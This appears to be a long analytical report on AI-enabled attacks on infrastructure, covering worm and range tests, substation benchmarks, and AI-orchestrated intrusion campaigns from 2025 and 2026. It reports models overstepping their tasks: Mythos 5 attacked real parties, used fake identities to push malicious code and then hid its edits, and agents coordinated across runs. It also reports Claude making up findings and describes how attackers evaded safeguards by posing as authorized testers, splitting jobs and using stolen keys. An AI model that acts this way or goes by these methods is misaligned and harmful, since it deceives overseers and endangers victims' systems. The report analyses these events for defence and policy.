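The network was an easy target. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none ran active defensive software. The worm spread to only about three machines a day, while WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands within days. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the experiment as stronger evidence of adaptation than of an ability to stay hidden, partly because the Toronto team deliberately left out stealth. It adds that separating networks, isolating machines, revoking passwords and patching would all still block the worm.

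A pumping station is unlikely to have a data-center processor, so a copy of the worm there would have to keep contacting a larger machine elsewhere. If the utility cut the connection between its office and its controls, that copy probably could not plan anything.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models could break into a machine and set up a working copy of a model there, which is close to a single generation of such a worm. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for the earlier Opus 4. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33%.

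### Industrial equipment

Controlling an office network completes only the first of the two stages that Assante and Lee describe. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to solve it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, half its success rate on the office range. The agent again starts with access to the network, and nobody defends it.

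*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on digital substations, the parts of a power grid where networked devices control circuit breakers and protect equipment from faults. Of its 81 tasks, 30 involve reading configuration files, 30 involve interpreting recorded network traffic, and 21 require the model to act on a running simulated device, for example by opening a breaker. When a task requires changing the device's state, a separate program checks whether the change happened.

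The models were good at reading. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on the files and 85% on the traffic with nothing but general-purpose tools. They had more trouble with the running device, unless the researchers gave them tools that handle the substation's communication standards:

| Model | Live tasks, general tools | Live tasks, substation tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 77% |
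| GPT-5 nano | 40% | 57% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (open-weight) | 31% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 397B (open-weight) | 26% | 82% |

The tools mattered more than the choice of model, since Qwen with them did much better than GPT-5.1 without them. Attackers could build such tools once and use them on many substations that follow the same standards, which would partly solve the problem of copying a method from one plant to another. The median run with GPT-5.1 took 25 seconds and cost three cents.

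A real substation would be harder to attack than the one Keppler and colleagues simulated, which used standard software for the devices instead of the manufacturers' own and had no physical equipment attached. They also report low success on the most damaging tasks, such as disabling a protective function. But GPT-5.1 is well behind the models that now lead AISI's tests, so newer models would probably score higher.

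Booz Allen tested AI models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when something blocked them. Starting from a compromised machine at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, reports that they also moved physical equipment. Tests on real equipment are stronger evidence than simulations, but a perfect score mostly shows that the scenarios were too easy to reveal the models' limits. Booz Allen also chose the scenarios and sells a defense against such attacks.

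Researchers at the security company Forescout had a working exploit for one WAGO programmable logic controller and used Claude to adapt it to a different WAGO controller. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the process ended with a ruined controller. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) also describes tests in which Claude helped develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use.

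If each adaptation cost $500, covering 20 kinds of controller would cost $10,000, plus the price of the controllers, some of which would be destroyed in the process. A criminal gang could afford that. Even with control of a device, the gang wouldn't know what the attached pump does or what would happen if it stopped. But ruining the controller may be enough for an attacker who only wants to cause trouble.

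### Planning an attack

Whether an intrusion does physical damage seems to depend on the attackers' knowledge of the machinery. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws that conclusion from a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty attacks on industrial organizations in the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful of the attacks reached the machinery. If AI can supply this knowledge, it removes one of the main obstacles for unskilled attackers.

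Frenos, which sells security products for industrial operators, ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that 2,520 of the tests asked for a complete attack plan. The researchers gave each model an objective and information about possible targets, and the model had to put together the steps.

- Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts.
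- Three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier managed only 17.9% to 31.9%.
- The best foreign open-weight model managed 36.2%, and the best American one 5.2%.

If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made 252, so differences this large aren't luck. But Frenos didn't name the models, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the top three are simply newer or have something else in common. Oddly, a freely available model also beat three frontier ones, possibly because Frenos's fairly simple setup suited some models better than others.

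The study tested only planning. A model that writes a good plan may still fail to carry it out, as the weaker CritBench models did when they moved from reading files to operating a device. The models also received information that a real attacker would first have to steal. At a 36.2% success rate, an attacker who could easily retry would get at least one good plan from five independent tries 89% of the time. The attacker would then have to recognize the good plan, which takes some of the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

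In *LLM-Guided Cyber-Physical Attack Path Identification in Smart Grids* (2026), Elshazly, Roberts and colleagues described a small academic test grid to three open-weight models and asked which points would matter most in an attack. They compared the answers with those from a separate simulation of cascading failures, which the models never saw. Giving the models a structured way of reasoning about threats raised the overlap between their top three communication nodes and the simulation's from about 33% to as much as 100%. Whole attack paths matched the simulation's by at most 48%. The test grid has only 14 junctions, while real grids can have thousands. The models were also small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so getting a rough idea of where a grid is weak doesn't seem to require a leading model.

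### How long safeguards on closed models help

Testers usually switch off a closed model's safeguards to see what the model can do. In ordinary use, the company that runs the model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban customers. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once attackers run it on their own computers, so much of the risk depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

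In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from AISI's short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 did only about as well as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. Since a real attack is more like a range than a short task, the longer lag is probably the better guide, although AISI has few ranges to base it on.

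Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their large jump in April 2026. A lag of six or seven months would bring open-weight models of similar ability in October or November, though AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. Kimi K3 had made part of it by July, when it had completed The Last Ones once and averaged 17 steps, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. It did worse on a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. UK AISI and CAISI found that it didn't achieve the most serious result, running the attacker's own code, for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so for 20 on average.

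Safeguards on a closed model therefore keep its hacking abilities from the general public for perhaps half a year. The delay is useful if defenders spend it fixing their systems, but a plant that installs updates every six months would get only one or two chances. The safeguards built into open-weight models add little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got around this by retrying a few times. Closed models also refuse inconsistently. In a Booz Allen test described by The Next Web, one model declined a task that a cyber-tuned model from the same family carried out.

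Open-weight models are also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lag doesn't protect against what older models can already do with better software around them, as with the Toronto worm, which ran on a model from 2025.

### Tests that reached real systems

Several models attacked real organizations during tests in 2026 without being asked to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one case. In July, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two ranges, with their cyber safeguards off and internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

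In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Another agent left messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used its accounts. The activity began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed it on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

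The AI companies have disclosed similar cases:

- Anthropic described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. Its testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet and they broke into real systems.
- OpenAI's models tried to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Hugging Face fended them off, with real effort and with the help of open-weight models.
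- Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, as CNN reported in August 2026.
- Google confirmed a similar case in September, when The Indian Express reported that Gemini had hacked three companies.

Unlike in the range tests, nobody had planted weaknesses in these victims' systems for a model to find. The cases show that a model working alone can break into at least some real companies. How well the victims had protected themselves is much less clear, and none of the cases involved a utility's controls. The attempts failed where a person or a security team was paying attention, as at Hugging Face and the open-source project.

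These tests also make an unintended outage more plausible. Nakasone's scenario starts with a state that has broken into a water system, but in the July incident, agents given a puzzle targeted real people because that looked like a way to solve it. An agent that a utility uses to test its office network could cross into the control network for much the same reason and disrupt equipment there simply by searching for devices. The outage would probably be small, because one agent is unlikely to disrupt hundreds of water systems at once.

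AISI's setup made the behavior more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. It is also unclear to what extent Mythos 5 thought the scenario was fictional. In its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

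AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access, which should make a repeat during its own tests less likely. But the tendency remains, and in September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and agents lose nothing by setting off alerts. Its designers also made sure that a path to the end exists. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each of the 32 steps (an invented figure), only 19% of attacks would get through unnoticed, and a model that finishes 65% of its runs undefended would finish about 13%. At a 1% chance per step, it would still finish 47%. Because the result depends so heavily on the defenders, a range without them can't show how often a real attack would succeed.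 AISI is adding active defenses to its ranges.

Unfamiliar equipment is another gap, because language models are trained on much more text about Windows and Linux than about a pump controller that an engineer configured for one town 20 years ago. Booz Allen's models handled unfamiliar industrial systems, which counts against this objection, but only in one laboratory. In Forescout's experiment, the researchers lost a device just by moving from one controller to another by the same maker.

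Physical safety systems are harder to simulate. Many plants have equipment that shuts a process down when pressure or temperature leaves the safe range, and some of it is purely mechanical, so software can't disable it. CritBench can confirm that a simulated breaker opened, but not how the rest of the grid would respond. Safety systems also protect machinery better than they protect service. If an attack triggers a safety shutdown at a water plant, the pumps are undamaged, but customers may lose water until staff restart them.

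Ranges also leave out some things that would help an attacker. The agents work alone, but in a real attack a person could step in when a model gets stuck at step 11. AISI found that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, and a state could easily pay for more tokens.

When an agent fails on a test range, the testers can start another run. A model that solves Cooling Tower 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Against a real utility, the first failure might alert the staff and prevent further attempts, leaving the attacker with only a 30% chance of success overall. Fear of retaliation or arrest also deters people from launching attacks, but it would do little to prevent an outage that nobody meant to cause.

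## The AI-run intrusion campaigns reported in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic described two campaigns in which attackers got its model to do the same work that models do in tests with the safeguards off, even though Anthropic was monitoring it. The tests alone couldn't show whether this would happen. A criminal stole data from at least 17 organizations and demanded money to keep it private, and a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state spied on companies and governments. Both used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, and told it they were doing authorized security work.

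### A month of data extortion

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, covers the criminal campaign, which the company tracks as GTG-2002. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and a defense contractor. They had little in common because the attacker picked them by opportunity, using Claude to scan thousands of remote-access systems around the world for weak ones.

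This attacker threatened to publish the stolen files instead of using the usual ransomware tactic of locking the victims' computers. The attacker demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin within two or three days, though elsewhere in the same report Anthropic puts some demands above $500,000. Claude read the stolen financial records to estimate what each victim could pay, then wrote a ransom note to match. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

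It is hard to tell how closely the attacker directed Claude. The attacker gave Claude a file of standing instructions with preferred methods, but Claude chose how to get into each network, which data to take and how to word the threats. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", a remark that OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* repeats. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that people had still been very much in the loop. Both statements could be true if the attacker watched every step but rarely changed anything. The logs in the report aren't evidence either way, because Anthropic simulated them as illustrations. The campaign was probably near the border between AI-assisted and AI-orchestrated.

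### The espionage campaign, phase by phase

The second campaign is a clearer case of an AI-orchestrated attack. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and named the group behind it GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

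The attackers had first built a framework, a program that split an attack into small jobs, passed them to separate copies of Claude and kept track of the results. Each job looked harmless on its own. The campaign then went through six phases:

1. Choosing targets. People picked the organizations and persuaded Claude to take part by posing as employees of a security company. Claude did very little at this point.
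2. Reconnaissance. Claude mapped each target's systems, working on several targets at once and keeping separate records for each. In one of the successful intrusions, it mapped the internal network and picked out the most valuable systems. People gave it hardly any guidance.
3. Finding weaknesses. Claude looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and checked whether the code would work. It then wrote up its findings, and a person decided whether to go ahead with the break-in.
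4. Moving through the network. Claude collected login details and tried them on other systems to learn what each one opened. People reviewed what it had collected and authorized access to especially sensitive systems.
5. Taking data. Claude searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by their value as intelligence. People made the final choice of what to take.
6. Documentation. Claude kept notes throughout, so that work could resume after a break or pass to someone else. Anthropic has evidence that the group later handed lasting access to other teams.

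Anthropic gives timings for two examples. In one, Claude found a flaw, exploited it and explored the network behind it in one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review. If the shortest reviews went with the shortest jobs and the longest with the longest, human review took about 3 to 5% of the total time. At ten minutes of review for every four hours of Claude's work, one person could in principle keep 24 such jobs going at once.

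Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the campaign as a whole. In its shorter announcement of the same title (2025), it estimates that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December that he thought one operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team (transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The estimates are reasonably consistent, because people who still do 10 to 20% of the work can handle five to ten times as much of it as before.

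That gain shrinks when the AI's work needs a lot of checking, as it did in this campaign. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to verify every result. If people would otherwise do 10% of the work, and checking false reports adds another 10% of the original work, their output rises fivefold instead of tenfold. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Graham added that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques and that most of the attempted break-ins failed.

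The attackers also got around Anthropic's safeguards for a while by spreading the work over many accounts and hiding where their connections came from. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the activity within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, which is a long time given that a break-in can take four hours. The company then spent another ten days tracing victims and banning accounts as it found them.

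### How much of the difficult work Claude did

Much of the argument over the espionage campaign concerns the 80 to 90% figure for AI's share. Anthropic has described it as a share of tactical operations, of tasks, of the campaign and of work that previously required people, which are different measures. A count of tasks gives a routine scan the same weight as the choice of which government to spy on, so AI could do 90% of the tasks and still leave most of the difficult work to people.

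Klein's own account partly supports this objection. He told CyberScoop (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*) that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had done it. The 80 to 90% figure covers the attacks but not the work of building the framework.

That matters less the more often the attackers reuse the framework. Suppose, with invented figures, that people spend 500 hours building the framework and each campaign then takes 1,000 hours of work, 900 of them done by AI. AI's share of the first campaign is 90%, or 60% if the framework is counted. Over ten campaigns with the same framework, AI's share of all the work, including the framework, is 86%. So Klein's point is a good reason to doubt that beginners could have run this operation in 2025, but it doesn't help much in estimating how fast a group can expand once it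 has a working framework.

Another objection is that common tools explain the result. Anthropic reports that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing programs. CyberScoop quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, as saying that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to accept and thought existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University considered the story plausible but probably overstated, since states have automated parts of their hacking for years.

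Scripts could have done some of this work, such as checking thousands of systems for a known flaw. They are much less useful for jobs that differ from one victim to the next, such as writing code for a particular weakness or deciding which of a company's databases a spy would want. In the database example, Claude did a series of such jobs before anyone reviewed them. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were trivial and that the new part was an AI largely running the sequence. His reading fits the evidence best, because Anthropic never said that the individual techniques were new.

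The size of the gain is still uncertain. Jen Easterly, the former CISA director, pointed out that outsiders don't know which tasks AI sped up, how often people had to step in or how reliable the results were. Measuring the gain would require a comparison with the same operators using the same tools without Claude, which a report on a real campaign can't provide.

Anthropic also treated the speed of the requests as proof that the model was acting autonomously. Its announcement gave a rate of thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. A person can't type that fast, but an ordinary program can send requests at that speed. The rate therefore shows that software was feeding jobs to Claude, but not how much Claude had to work out for itself.

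### What outsiders could check

Security companies that report an intrusion usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of their files. Other organizations can search their own records for these traces. Anthropic published none for the espionage campaign. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders therefore could not tell from the report whether they had been victims too.

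The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected similar complaints from people who work in the field. One of them, who writes as djnn, noted that Anthropic hadn't named the tools or explained how a security team might recognize an AI agent on its network. The Stack contrasted this with an October 2025 report by the security company Volexity on a group that it believed was linked to China and using language models. Volexity included the group's techniques and indicators of compromise.

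Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to make them public. Graham repeated under oath that Anthropic had shared them with partners, including other leading AI labs. Private sharing answers the charge that nobody outside Anthropic could use the evidence, but it doesn't help organizations without such an agreement, which probably include most water utilities and small hospitals.

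Anthropic was somewhat more open about why it blames China. Klein and Graham cited the attackers' infrastructure, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and the attackers' working hours. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, with lunch breaks, and took weekends and Chinese holidays off. Working hours are weak evidence because a careful group could fake them. The overlap in infrastructure would be stronger evidence, but outsiders can't examine it, and Klein said there was more he couldn't disclose.

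Later accounts of the campaign aren't necessarily independent confirmation. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, part of the security organization's widely used catalog of attackers' techniques, lists more than two dozen techniques for this case. The entries on individual techniques all cite the same source, apparently Anthropic's own report. The congressional hearing also started from that report, though House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) described the operation more cautiously than Anthropic did, as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

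Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic has an interest in how people read the case. At the hearing, Graham used it to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and a report that a spy agency found Claude useful also helps advertise it. But Anthropic had to admit that attackers had fooled its model and used it against other companies for up to two weeks. It also volunteered the invented login details and the failed break-ins, which make the campaign look less impressive. It seems much more likely that Anthropic overstated the AI's independence than that it made up the campaign.

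Several critics asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Graham's simpler explanation was that they used Claude because American models were the best available. Either is possible, but Graham's doesn't require the attackers to have wanted their operation to fail.

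### What an AI company can see

Reports from AI companies contain evidence that is hard to get elsewhere, because the companies can read the attackers' instructions and the model's replies. Victims and the security firms that help them see only what happened on the network, and have to guess whether AI was involved. Volexity based its conclusion that AI was involved on the attackers' nonsensical decisions, the pace of the attacks and the variety of the campaigns, and acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could be conclusive.

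An AI company sees a victim's network mainly through what the model reports, which is a serious weakness when the model tends to report successes that never happened. Anthropic says it validated the handful of intrusions it counts in the espionage campaign. For the extortion campaign, it says only that at least 17 organizations were "potentially" affected. The best evidence would combine the company's logs with what investigators found at the victims.

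Threat reports are also a poor guide to how common such attacks are. Anthropic sees only the misuse of Claude that it detects, and it publishes the cases it finds most notable. The two campaigns reported in 2025 could be the only ones or a small fraction of the total, and a rise in reports from one year to the next could come from better detection. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers are the most likely to escape notice.

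Other companies have seen something similar, if less dramatic. Royal Hansen, a vice president at Google, told the same hearing that state-backed attackers had until recently used AI mainly for research, troubleshooting and writing. During 2025, Google's researchers found malicious programs in real operations that called on a language model to write new code while they ran. Hansen described this use of AI as still nascent. Google's findings support the general direction of Anthropic's account but don't confirm the 80 to 90% figure.

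### Later cases

The best support for Anthropic's account so far comes from later campaigns, although Anthropic is again the main source. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report concludes that the approach Anthropic documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including state spies, criminals and political activists. It mentions the 2025 espionage campaign as a precedent but adds no evidence about it.

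Several of the new cases resemble the 2025 campaigns:

- A single French-speaking activist tracked 42 targets connected with European politics, including parties, media outlets and their software suppliers, and got inside at least 14.
- Russian-speaking criminals attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, repeating one successful method with slight changes for each. They wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and never got it.
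- People linked to the criminal collective ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours.
- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly connected with Ukraine and European defense. When security software detected its malicious programs, agents rewrote them until it no longer did.

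People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic warns against equating autonomy with harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions.

The framework, the hard part of the 2025 espionage campaign, has also become easier to obtain. Anthropic found attackers using publicly available frameworks that do much of what GTG-1002 had to build itself. In the invented example, a group that downloads its framework saves most of the 500 hours. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with its Mythos or Fable models, so the attackers used weaker models than the ones that lead the range tests.

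The 2026 report includes indicators of compromise for several of the groups. Microsoft had described part of the Russian operation in July, in a report on attackers who redirected hotel guests' internet traffic to deliver malicious software. Both reports help answer the earlier criticism, and Microsoft's is outside evidence that the intrusions took place. Claims about how much of the work AI did still rest on Anthropic's reading of its own logs.

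Banning accounts proved a weaker defense than it had looked in 2025. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which mixed the attacks with those customers' ordinary traffic. The ShinyHunters group used a key stolen from one victim for about three weeks, partly to attack others. An attacker using stolen keys doesn't pay for the AI, and the AI company can't ban the account without cutting off a legitimate customer.

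Anthropic goes further, probably too far, in saying that intent now distinguishes criminals from states more than sophistication does. In another case, Chinese-speaking operators used Claude to look for flaws in security products around the clock, and found several that nobody had known about. Two of the operators were undergraduates, but one of those two had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. AI may do more for people like them than for complete beginners.

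### From stolen data to failed services

The 2025 campaigns show that AI can shorten the work of breaking into a real organization and help a few people attack many organizations at once. Both findings support parts of the case for expecting an infrastructure attack first. The campaigns are also some evidence that attackers can reuse the same tools on many targets, since one group used the same framework against about 30 networks and Claude adapted the details to each one. If attacks on utilities have been rare partly because every network needs its own specialists, that obstacle is getting smaller for office systems.

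Neither campaign showed control of physical equipment. Both stayed in what Assante and Lee call the first stage of an industrial attack. Chemical manufacturers were among the espionage group's targets, but the successful intrusions Anthropic describes were at technology companies and government agencies. The case in the 2026 report that comes closest to equipment involved an energy company, where ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could change the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic doesn't say they did so, and criminals seeking a ransom have a reason to exaggerate.

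Attacking many targets in parallel is also more useful for theft than for causing a large outage. If "a handful" of intrusions means four out of 30, the attackers got into about 13% of their targets. If the attempts were independent, a spy satisfied with any of the 30 had a 99% chance of getting into at least one, while someone who wanted to shut down one particular grid operator would have had only a 13% chance of getting in. At that rate, stopping 300 small water systems would require attacking about 2,250 of them, or 75 campaigns of this size. Small utilities are probably easier to enter than large technology companies, so the real number could be much lower. But this estimate assumes that every break-in gives the attacker control of the pumps, which none of the 2025 break-ins did.

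Claude's errors would also matter more in a plant. A spy can test a password Claude invented in a few seconds, but a false belief about what a valve does is much harder to test without operating the valve, and a wrong guess might set off an alarm or have no effect. Human reviewers could approve a break-in or a list of files in ten minutes, but a plan for damaging a turbine would need a reviewer who understands turbines.

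Hospitals and emergency services are more exposed, because an attacker can disrupt them without reaching any industrial controls. Losing patient records or a dispatch system may be enough. The extortionist had already broken into organizations of this kind and chose to steal data instead of locking it. One of Anthropic's simulated logs lists destroying backups and encrypting the whole network among the things the attacker's access made possible, so going from theft to disruption might have required only a different instruction.

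Even so, the harm was far below every threshold for a serious disaster. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of $1 billion. Cleanup would have raised the total, but probably not a hundredfold.

Anthropic can ban the Claude accounts that the espionage group used to break in, but the group passed its access to other teams, and a team with working logins doesn't need Claude to keep using them. If one of the victims were a utility, an outage could come months later, and investigators examining the final attack might find no AI in it.

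## AI-assisted intrusions aimed at utilities

Three cases from 2026 involved utilities or their equipment more directly than the 2025 campaigns did. AI agents looked for weaknesses at energy companies in Taiwan, Claude tried to log in to a control gateway at a Mexican water utility, and unknown attackers used AI-written scripts against industrial controllers in the United States. Investigators haven't reported an outage from any of them. In each successive case, the attackers got closer to physical equipment, but there is less public evidence.

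### Twelve waves against Taiwan

In early July 2026, attackers ran a four-day campaign against the Taiwanese government with a system they had built from publicly available AI models and two open-source agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. The system attacked in twelve waves, with up to eight agents working at once on different targets or methods. Dream, an Israeli security company, later found an online archive of the attackers' working files, which held 1,395 files according to SecurityBrief Asia. The fullest account of Dream's findings is SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026).

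Some retellings make this sound like an attack on the power supply. The Chinese trade publication CBINEWS reported in *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026) that the agents had broken into Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Dream made a weaker claim, quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, that the agents were "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses, which means looking for ways in rather than breaking in. *The Automated AI Attack Has Arrived*, from the network security vendor Illumio, also describes scanning. The confusion may come partly from the word "target", since Ynet's *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026) lists the nuclear agency and the justice ministry together as targets. The nuclear agency is a regulator, so even a successful break-in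 there would more likely have given the attackers documents than control of a reactor.

It isn't clear how much the attackers cared about energy. The notes to a podcast by Webster and Wiley (2026), *Inside the AI Hack That Hunted Taiwan's Energy Vulnerabilities*, describe weaknesses in Taiwan's energy systems as a primary target. Dream describes the energy companies as an expansion beyond the primary targets. Dream's account seems safer to rely on because Dream had the attackers' files.

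The agents did get into government systems. They mapped 21 connected systems, worked out the passwords of 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The passwords followed a pattern based on employee numbers. Eighty-four of the accounts also gave access to internal systems, because those systems relied on the same login service and required no further proof of identity.

The agents had predicted a 99% chance that this last step would work, and it worked 98.8% of the time. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because one decision about which logins to trust made all 84 successes possible. The agents were therefore right about one thing rather than 84. The successes do illustrate how a shared weakness lets attackers copy one method to many targets.

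The agents chose between routes by scoring each on the share of its steps they had confirmed and the chance that something would block it. For example, using invented numbers, a route with three of five steps confirmed and a 10% chance of a block might score 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. When a method failed, the agents searched vulnerability databases and published research for another and tried it in a later wave. They also discarded seven false leads, including a supposed database flaw that turned out to be an email server responding too slowly.

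The people behind GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign, had to do this kind of checking themselves. Dream's figure, though, covers only the mistakes that the agents caught.

The agents were much less successful at finding new flaws. According to TechRadar, they analyzed sample code for the government's login system, but nothing they found led to a confirmed attack on the live systems. They got in instead through exposed test interfaces, data services that required no login, and guessable passwords.

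Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes this was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a repost of a CNN report. "Fully automated" is probably too strong, because Taiwan's digital ministry found that the hackers combined conventional operations with AI agents. The ministry could see things that Dream might have missed, since a manual break-in doesn't necessarily leave a record in the agents' files. People also seem to have picked the first targets, and Dream emphasized that such a system needs a lot of careful adjustment before it works. The attack was AI-orchestrated in much the same sense as GTG-1002.

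Taiwan's ministry began issuing warnings on July 20, probably more than a week after the last wave. It said the affected bodies had successfully "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). Exploring ChatGPT, a newsletter that summarizes Dream's report, adds that the agents had set up lasting access to government systems, which made the cleanup important. As far as Dream's findings show, the attackers looked for ways into the energy companies but got no further.

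### A water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown person or group broke into several Mexican government organizations. In January, they entered the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files in late February and published its findings in April.

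Gambit asked Dragos, which specializes in industrial security, to examine the part of the campaign that involved the utility. In Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the company describes more than 350 files, most of them attack scripts that AI had written. The attacker used two companies' models for different jobs:

- Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and fixed them when they failed. Its main program ran to 17,000 lines and had 49 modules, all built on publicly known techniques.
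- OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote structured reports in Spanish.

Claude also wrote software for controlling the machines the attacker had taken over, and improved it from a basic version to a professional standard within two days. Dragos thinks the attacker's tools would otherwise have taken days or weeks to develop, and that Claude cut this to hours.

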